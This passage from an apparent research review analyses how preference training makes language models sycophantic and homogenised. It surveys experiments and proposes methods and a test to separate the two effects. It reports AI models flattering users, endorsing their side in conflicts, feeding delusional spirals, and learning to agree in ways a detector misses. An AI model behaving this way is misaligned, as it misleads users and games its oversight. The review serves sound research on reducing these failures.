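| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
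| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages imply that in the first experiment, the average belief in being right was about 3.3 among people the AI contradicted and 5.3 among those it endorsed, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. In the live chat, where people discussed their own quarrels, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2. These people thought they were more right than wrong even when the AI contradicted them, and agreement strengthened that belief.

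Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects, and neither did whether the answer sounded human or machine-like. A later version of the research involved more than 2,400 people, and the researchers say that recognising flattery doesn't protect against it (Stanford Report, 2026). Participants also rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). People who mistake agreement for a neutral opinion have little reason to ask anyone else.

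Sycophantic chatbots may support a user's view by leaving out other people's perspectives. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict and to consider that person's point of view. The Decoder quotes an example with the same omission, in which a user asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that parks leave out bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

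These experiments are the best evidence that sycophancy can create an echo chamber in the strict sense, because the researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot agreed with the user. They also separate sycophancy from narrowing better than most studies do. The two chatbots differed in whether they endorsed the user, and the design did not depend on how varied their answers were.

The experiments compare endorsement with a less accommodating answer, so they don't show how far either one moved people from what they would have thought without advice. Part of the two-point difference in the first experiment may come from people who changed their minds when the AI contradicted them. Participants also gave their ratings right after a single answer or conversation, and the ratings measured intentions, not later apologies.

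Participants rated the sycophantic version's answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train models on such ratings, they will reward agreement. If people return to the assistants that agree with them, they will hear less disagreement even if the models don't change.

### When the user asks one-sided questions

Users can also build an echo chamber through the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) studied this in two experiments on search. The first compared conventional web search with conversational search, in which a language model answers in prose. People using conversational search asked more biased questions, meaning ones that leaned towards what they already believed. In the second experiment, the language model's answers favoured one view. When that view matched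 the user's, the questions became even more biased.

The researchers chose the model's opinion, so this experiment doesn't show that ordinary assistants agree with their users. It does show that when an assistant agrees with a user, the user's next question is more leading. That makes it easier for the assistant to agree again. Conversational search on its own seems to start this process, so part of the effect may not come from preference training.

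### The same answer for everyone

Studies of whole populations have mostly found the reverse problem. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, often put nearly all its probability on one answer to questions that divided the public. The model is now out of date, but this result was an early sign that preference training can replace a spread of opinions with a single one.

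Later work found similar narrowing outside politics. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' output with the human writing that such models learn from. The models' book reviews were much more uniformly positive than those by human reviewers, and the researchers traced much of the narrowing to alignment training. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on open-ended requests, a model repeats itself and models from different developers give strikingly similar answers. For example, many of them wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

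Mode collapse within each model can't explain the similarity between models. If ten metaphors are equally good and two models each settle on one independently, there is only a 10% chance that they settle on the same one. For different models to collapse onto the same metaphor more often than that, they must share some influence. They may have learned from much the same text, been trained on answers from the same older models, or been rewarded by raters with the same taste for conventional writing.

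This kind of sameness differs from an echo chamber because it exposes users to a view they may disagree with. If a model gives everyone a view that only 30% of users hold, it contradicts the other 70%. A model that mirrors each user's views would contradict none of them, and, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, its answers would look varied when pooled across users.

The 30% who already hold the model's view hear their own opinion in both situations, so they can't tell the two apart. For them, a uniform model works as an echo chamber even though it isn't adapting to anyone. If models share the views of one social group, as Santurkar and colleagues found, members of that group will encounter less disagreement than everyone else.

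### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Narrowing can also make it harder to get a different perspective from a model on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes this "steerability loss" from "default collapse", in which a model gives one perspective nearly every time when the prompt doesn't specify one. Either can occur without the other. For example, an assistant might always suggest recipes with meat by default but adapt easily when told that the user is vegan.

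The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each value, which made 12 runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. To see whether the effects would spread, they excluded all the questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other subjects, from the training data.

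At each checkpoint, a model faced three tasks:

- In the default task, it chose between the two actions with no hint about which value to apply.
- In the steering task, it had to choose according to one end of the value, then according to the other. A question counted as a success only if the model followed both instructions.
- In the recognition task, it had to say which action expressed a given end of the value, without adopting it.

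Under supervised fine-tuning, default collapse occurred within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, with the models choosing the trained side on nearly all unseen questions. This happened for both ends of all six values, even where the starting model had leaned the other way. It extended to work and family, and to free-form answers, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. The models seem to have learned something about the value itself, not just a set of answers.

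Steerability took longer to disappear. At first, all three models could take either side of a value when prompted, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested. In both RLHF and DPO, models lost more steerability by the same number of training steps when the KL penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, steerability lasted even longer, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

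Steering might fail because a model can no longer recognise which answer matches the requested side, or because it recognises that answer but doesn't give it. Recognition declined at much the same rate as steerability, and models rarely followed both instructions on questions where they failed to recognise the matching answers. On fewer questions, a model recognised the right answer for the requested side but didn't give it. Most of the failures therefore look like failures of recognition rather than refusals.

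Dierking and colleagues then took fully trained Llama-3.1 models, whose recognition and steerability had fallen close to zero, and fine-tuned them briefly on recognition questions. Both measures rose above 90% on unseen questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so the models may partly have relearned how to read that kind of prompt. The researchers say the result doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The speed of the recovery suggests that training had made the opposing view hard to reach without erasing it.

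None of these results depended on PPO. Each question had only two permitted answers, so the team could calculate the RLHF objective exactly, without sampling answers or clipping updates. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO had a similar effect. The training signal was also deliberately extreme, with every example favouring one side. Commercial assistants learn from a mixture of goals and raters, so the experiments show what one-sided pressure can do but don't measure how much steerability today's assistants have lost.

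### A fixed view can reduce mirroring

If a model can't voice a view even when told to, it is unlikely to voice it just because a user mentions holding it. Strong collapse onto one side of an issue should therefore make a model mirror its users less. Dierking and colleagues didn't test this, because no user in their experiments stated an opinion, but the measures of gap and push from the studies of factual questions show how it could happen.

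Suppose two users disagree about an issue with two sides, A and B, and each user's stated opinion shifts the model's log odds by 2 towards that user's side. Training then strengthens the model's own preference for A. The table shows how often each user hears their own view.

| Model's own log odds for A | User who believes A | User who believes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
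| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |

Users' opinions have the same effect on the log odds in every row, so the model is no less sensitive to them. It mirrors users less because its own preference has become too strong for their opinions to overturn. In this example, sycophancy falls as narrowing increases, whereas the narrowing view predicts that they rise together.

The gain is uneven, because the user who believes B now meets more disagreement while the user who believes A meets almost none. The argument also does not apply to a model that has collapsed onto the rule "agree with the user". Further training on that rule would strengthen the model's tendency to agree rather than its own preference, so both users would hear their own views more often.

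Making a model less steerable is a poor way to reduce sycophancy, because following an instruction to argue for a view isn't sycophantic. A student preparing for a debate may ask for the best case for a position she rejects, and the answer would show her an argument she would otherwise have missed. The assistant would be sycophantic if it presented the same case as its own judgment because she had said she believed it. The text is similar in both situations, so a test that counts only how often the model argues for the position in the user's prompt would confuse them.

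For the same reason, steerability offers some protection against homogenisation. Users of a steerable model can still ask what the other side would say, even if its default answers are narrow. If the model has lost steerability as well as variety in its default answers, they have to look elsewhere for opposing views.

### Spirals within a conversation

The experiments on personal conflicts measured people only once, so they can't show how some users have reportedly become convinced of outlandish ideas over long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a formal model of such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user is perfectly rational and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The chatbot responds to the opinion the user has expressed, and sometimes chooses what to report in order to confirm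 it.

A hypothetical example shows how a rational user can go wrong. Suppose a claim is false, and 40% of the relevant facts support it while 60% count against it. If the claim were true, those percentages would be reversed. A user who assumes the chatbot reports facts at random should multiply the odds of the claim by 1.5 after each supporting fact and divide them by 1.5 after each contrary one.

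An honest chatbot that reports 20 facts will typically give eight that support the claim and 12 that don't. A user who starts out 60% sure of the claim ends up about 23% sure. A sycophantic chatbot looks at two facts each turn and reports a supporting one if it can, which is 64% of the time. Over 20 turns, it reports about 13 supporting facts and seven contrary ones, and a user who keeps leaning towards the claim ends up roughly 94% sure. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chose these true facts at random.

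If the user had started out doubting the claim, the same chatbot would have picked facts against it and made the user more confident of the truth. A sycophantic chatbot therefore polarises people by pushing each of them further towards the side they first leaned to. Homogenisation makes people's views more alike, which is another reason to treat it separately from sycophancy.

In their simulations, Chandra and colleagues found that sycophancy makes such spirals more likely even for an ideal reasoner. Neither preventing the chatbot from making false statements nor warning the user that it might be sycophantic removed the effect.

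The warning's failure is more surprising. In the invented example, a user who knew the chatbot's exact rule could correct for it by giving less weight to each supporting fact and more to each contrary one. Real users know at most that a chatbot may flatter them. They can't tell how often it does so, or whether a particular answer is flattery.

The simulations show that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral under the model's assumptions. They don't show how often this happens to people, who may be worse at reasoning than the simulated user but can also close the chat, ask a friend or look something up. The spiral also doesn't require mode collapse. It would still develop if a chatbot phrased every reply differently and drew on a wide range of facts, as long as it selected those facts to please the user.

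Klem and Peters describe a 2026 audit in which Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 across 14 scenarios and scored each reply for flattery, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions, among other things. The average intensity of sycophancy was 1.98 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5 through the API, and 1.66 and 0.78 on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 was thus much less sycophantic in long conversations, though not free of sycophancy. A language model played the user throughout, so the audit shows what chatbots say to someone who is drifting into a delusion but can't show whether a person would believe it.

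### Loops between users and models

A slower feedback loop could involve a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what the users write. Each pass would entrench these beliefs and reduce their variety, and a false belief that became common early enough might never be corrected.

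The danger comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose people have weak evidence for a claim, enough to make them 62% sure, and a model trained on their writing gives the claim the same probability. If they treat the model's estimate as independent support, they become 73% sure. The next model is trained on their new writing, and consulting it makes them 88% sure. One more round makes them 98% sure, although no one has learned anything new about the claim. The speed of this example is unrealistic, since people would partly discount the model's estimate and new evidence would arrive between rounds.

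Qiu and colleagues support the hypothesis in three ways, which differ in strength. Their formal analysis shows that people and a shared model can become confident in a false belief if they trust one another enough. The analysis assumes idealised agents and does not establish how much people trust these systems in practice. Their simulations are more concrete because they replace the idealised agents with language models that exchange beliefs, but they still involve no people.

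The third kind of support comes from records of real conversations with GPT models, in which the researchers found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. This fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are hard to exclude. A new version can attract different users or make different tasks popular, and people may change what they ask because the model has become better at something. A slow loop of learning and relearning also seems more likely to cause a gradual decline than a sudden one.

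If the drops do reflect a loop, they are better evidence of homogenisation than of sycophancy. A model that only repeated each user's opinion back to them would entrench people's differences and leave the population about as varied as before. Diversity across users falls only if something draws them towards the same views, and a model that defaults to a narrow range of views does that more readily than one that agrees with everybody.

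## Whether correcting one effect changes the other

If narrowing causes sycophancy, a method that restores variety should also make a model agree less often with mistaken users. If a biased reward causes it, removing the bias should reduce agreement even when the answers stay narrow. Researchers have developed both kinds of method. Three of the diversity methods have been tested in detailed experiments, but the main results don't include a user who states a mistaken opinion. The formulas behind the methods still give fairly definite predictions. Restoring variety should reduce agreement on some prompts and increase it on others, while a penalty on agreement can reduce sycophancy without making the model's wording more varied.

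### Equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimal policy gives every good answer the same probability. Their method is called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers, the one that the reference model considers most likely becomes the anchor, z. The new reward is:

- r(y), if r(y) is below τ
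- r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)], if r(y) is τ or higher

With this reward, π_ref(y) cancels in the formula for the optimum, so every good answer gets the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). In the earlier simulated example at β = 0.1, the common answer's reward stays at 0.75 and the rarer answer's reward drops from 1 to 0.94, which makes the two answers equally likely.

On the task of producing a random 1 or 2, many MARA runs kept the two numbers about equally likely and were just as accurate as ordinary training. The researchers also tried MARA on Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model, counting the highest-scoring share of each batch as good. They compared it with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and measured quality with a second reward model not used in training.

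| Model | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and made wording more varied, but variety of meaning stayed below its starting level. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a convincing gain over RLOO. The outcome was similar in a drug design test, where MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but the molecules didn't fall into a larger number of structurally different groups.

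The effect on sycophancy would depend on which answers pass the threshold. Suppose ten possible answers to a mistaken user pass, of which seven agree with the user and three correct the mistake. A model trained with MARA would then agree 70% of the time, regardless of how the ten scores differed. That is an improvement if ordinary training would have brought agreement to 98%, but much worse if the reward favoured correction and ordinary training would have brought agreement close to zero. If only agreeing answers pass, MARA spreads the probability among them, and the model's answers become more varied but remain just as sycophantic. Setting the threshold at a high percentile makes this more likely when the reward favours agreement. MARA also adjusts only the answers that the model samples, so it can't restore a correction that the model never produces.

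### A separate weight for entropy

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own weight. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises:

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers, so β now controls only the pull towards the reference model. Ordinary RLHF is the case in which α equals β. The optimum is:

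π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

This is the ordinary optimum π* with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. Doubling α therefore flattens the distribution as a temperature of 2 would, but over whole answers instead of one token at a time. Raising the per-token temperature makes odd tokens more likely at every step, and over a long answer they make the text incoherent.

The researchers tested a version of soft preference learning that, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft preference learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and beat the more refined sampling methods on six. For one of the diversity measures, a language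 model rated how far the answers disagreed with one another, so the gain wasn't confined to wording.

Quality eventually fell as α rose and outputs became more varied. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but soft preference learning outperformed it by 10% on the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts at each.

TruthfulQA was the closest these experiments came to testing sycophancy. Setting α slightly above β gave higher accuracy and better calibration on it than DPO did. But the questions don't include a user's opinion, so the result can't show whether the model would resist one.

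The formula implies that a larger α would not make the model more resistant. Raising every probability to the same power leaves their order unchanged, so the most likely option at the ordinary optimum stays the most likely. A larger α would therefore not change the flip rate on a multiple-choice test that records the model's top choice.

Sampled answers would change, but they would not always improve. The table uses the earlier example, in which the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1. It treats each position as a single answer. The last column assumes that the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest, and 35% is within the range that Shapira and colleagues measured.

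| α | Agreement where the reward favours it | Agreement where the reward favours correction | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 5% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 24% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 44% |

As α rises, the model's responses to both kinds of prompt move towards an even split between agreeing and correcting. Average agreement rises because the reward favours correction on most prompts. Real reward gaps vary in size, so average agreement could rise or fall in practice. But on prompts where the reward favours correction, greater variety increases sycophancy, which is the opposite of what the narrowing view predicts.

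### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues aim for a policy that reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. They prove that this requires replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with weight 1. They train their models with PPO, so theirs is the most direct of these tests for classic RLHF.

The first attempt, which applied the entropy bonus to all answers, failed. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose to about 2,340, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the bonus rewarded the model for spreading its probability over them. The researchers therefore limited the bonus to answers that are likely enough under the reference model and kept the usual KL penalty for the others.

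This version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. The mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the better match didn't reliably bring more variety at each token. The reported entropy was usually lower than under ordinary RLHF, for example 1.71 instead of 1.85 in the OPT-1.3B run with the best match. These figures are probably averages per token, and the answers in that run were about twice as long, so the entropy of a whole answer may have risen.

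If a model matched the raters' preferences exactly, optimisation would no longer exaggerate their bias, but the bias would remain. With a reward gap of 0.5, such a model would agree with the user about 62% of the time. That is far below the 98% of ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1, but about twice the reference model's 30%. Xiao and colleagues want their policy to match preferences only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on personal opinion, so they do not intend it for questions where the user holds a mistaken factual belief.

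### Changing the data or the prompt

Some methods do not change the reward formula. GX-Chen and colleagues cite *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) as an example of selecting diverse training data. Such a method could reduce sycophancy if the selected answers took different positions. Selecting answers that express the same agreement in different words would make the model's wording more varied without making it more likely to disagree.

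*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) uses GFlowNets to align language models. A GFlowNet learns to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of searching for the highest reward. If an agreeing answer has a reward of 3 and a correcting one has a reward of 2, the model should agree 60% of the time. As with preference matching, the model gives the higher-reward answer more often but still gives the other.

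Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for several answers in a single reply, each with a probability, instead of asking the same question several times. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a 70–30 split but not sample from it, which suggests why this can work. The method might help a mistaken user, since the list may well include the correct answer. But the user's opinion is still in the prompt and could influence both the list and the probabilities.

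A developer can also train a model to match a chosen distribution of positions, as in the fine-tuning on survey answers. This could keep one side of a value question from disappearing, but on questions of fact, matching the public would teach the model to repeat a misconception as often as people believe it. Restoring one kind of diversity also doesn't necessarily restore another. Dierking and colleagues restored steerability by training on recognition questions, but this mostly left the default position unchanged.

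### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The reverse test is to reduce sycophancy and check whether diversity changes. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman subtract a measure of agreement from the reward. They measure agreement with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

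Shapira and colleagues work out how large such a penalty needs to be. The corrected reward is r(y) − λ · A(y), so only answers that agree with the user's mistake lose reward. They require that training not raise agreement above the reference model's level. Of the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum.

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−λ/β). Agreement therefore returns to its starting level when exp(−λ/β) · m₁ = m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are again the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The solution is:

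λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already lowers agreement and the penalty is zero.

When every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. It is harder to guess when scores vary. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while half of the agreeing answers score 1 and the other half score 0. The averages are equal, so the reward tilt is zero. The penalty still has to be 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1, because optimisation favours the agreeing answers that score 1, and does so more strongly at lower β. At β = 0.1, a model that starts at 30% agreement would reach 97% without a penalty, and about 90% with the penalty calculated for β = 1.

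Because all agreeing answers lose the same amount of reward, the formula leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, along with the ratios between the probabilities of corrections. A model that had collapsed onto one template for corrections would use that template more often. Agreement can therefore fall from 97% to 30% without answers becoming more varied within either position.

The variety of positions does change, and it can rise or fall. The next table uses the simpler example, with a constant gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1.

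| Penalty λ | Agreement | Entropy of the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.12 bits |
| 0.25 | 84% | 0.64 bits |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.03 bits |

Researchers would find that reducing sycophancy increases variety if they compared the first and third rows, but decreases it if they compared the last two.

A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still differ widely between prompts. Suppose the reward gap is 0.2 on half of the prompts and 0.8 on the other half. At β = 0.1, a single penalty of about 0.68 keeps the average at 30%, with agreement below 1% on the first half and about 60% on the second.

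The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. A language-model judge, a small classifier or a probe could do this, and PPO could apply the penalty to each answer as it is sampled. But users often imply a view without stating it, and neutral answers are hard to distinguish from mild endorsements. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Someone also has to establish that the user is wrong, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

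Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, so they have no measurements of diversity before and after. They also leave open how well the penalty would preserve the other benefits of preference training.

### Teaching a model to ignore the user's opinion

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the correct answer. For instance, the same false claim could appear twice, once from a user who believes it and once from a user who rejects it. The correct answer is "false" both times, so a model can't fit both examples by agreeing with the user.

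If this training succeeds, it should lower the diversity of answers across users. In the earlier two-user example, replacing constant agreement with the correct answer cuts the entropy across both users from 1 bit to zero and leaves within-prompt diversity unchanged. A study that pooled the answers would record less diversity, even though the model had only stopped telling one of the two users something false.

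The training might not carry over to how a model responds when a user objects to its answer, which Yao and colleagues found to be a largely separate weakness. Later preference training could also undo the gain, as Blank and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 suggest.

### When both effects fall together

Where the reward favours agreement, raising β can reduce both narrowing and sycophancy by weakening the reward's influence, without either reduction causing the other. Stopping training early also limits the reward's influence, so a drop in both effects would not show that one causes the other.

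On prompts where the reward favours correction, raising β increases both variety and agreement with the user. Average agreement across these prompts and those where the reward favours agreement could therefore fall, rise or stay the same, so researchers need to report the two kinds separately.

Measuring variety and sycophancy on the same prompts also confounds the two, because agreeing with the user is one of the positions a model can take. If a model that always agreed starts to take several positions, it must, by definition, agree less often. To show that narrowing causes sycophancy, an experiment has to narrow the model's answers on prompts other than those used to measure sycophancy.

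### An experiment that varies them separately

A decisive experiment would use PPO to train many copies of one supervised model, all based on the same set of human comparisons, while varying β and how the reward treats agreement. Researchers could fit a single reward model and raise or lower its score for agreeing answers by a fixed amount. Everything else the reward model had learned, such as giving clear writing higher scores, would then stay the same.

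Three versions of the reward would be enough: one that favours agreement, one that is neutral and one that favours correction. The neutral version can be defined with the formula for λ, if λ is allowed to be negative. For each prompt and each β, λ would be set so that m₁ equals m₀, which means the exact optimum agrees as often as the starting model. Equal average scores wouldn't achieve this, as the example with a reward tilt of zero showed. Any consistent rise in agreement under the neutral reward would have to come from the training process, for example from an early lead for agreeing answers.

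Combining the three rewards with three values of β, such as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, gives nine conditions. Each needs several runs to average out random variation. The table shows how agreement with mistaken users should change as β gets smaller and the model's answers become less varied.

| Reward | If narrowing causes sycophancy | If a biased reward causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours agreement | Rises | Rises |
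| Neutral | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Favours correction | Rises, or falls less than the reward predicts | Falls |

Only the second and third rows can be used to distinguish the two explanations, although the first probably resembles the case that worries developers most. If the effects are separate, a model's loss of diversity should also be a poor predictor of its sycophancy once the reward is known.

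In a further set of runs, researchers would reduce the variety of a model's answers only on prompts where the user states no opinion, such as requests for jokes, stories or holiday ideas, and then test how often it agrees with mistaken users. If a general loss of variety makes models defer to people, agreement should rise even though training never rewarded it. If agreement stays the same, the only loss of variety left to explain sycophancy would be the collapse onto agreement, which is itself what needs explaining.

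The study would need to separate several measurements that existing studies often combine. To measure diversity, researchers would record the variety of positions and the variety of wording within each position, starting with the pretrained model to include any losses during supervised fine-tuning. To measure sycophancy, they would have users with opposite beliefs ask the model the same question and object after it answers. They would also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would score well. The classifier that scores the final answers should differ from the one used in the reward, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the reward classifier.

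Researchers could isolate PPO's contribution by training further copies with DPO, on comparisons relabelled to match each version of the reward, and by applying best-of-N sampling to the starting model. They would compare the methods at equal distances from the reference model, because a method might otherwise look more harmful only because it had moved the model further. If PPO produced more agreement than the other methods at the same distance under the neutral reward, the algorithm would be adding to sycophancy.
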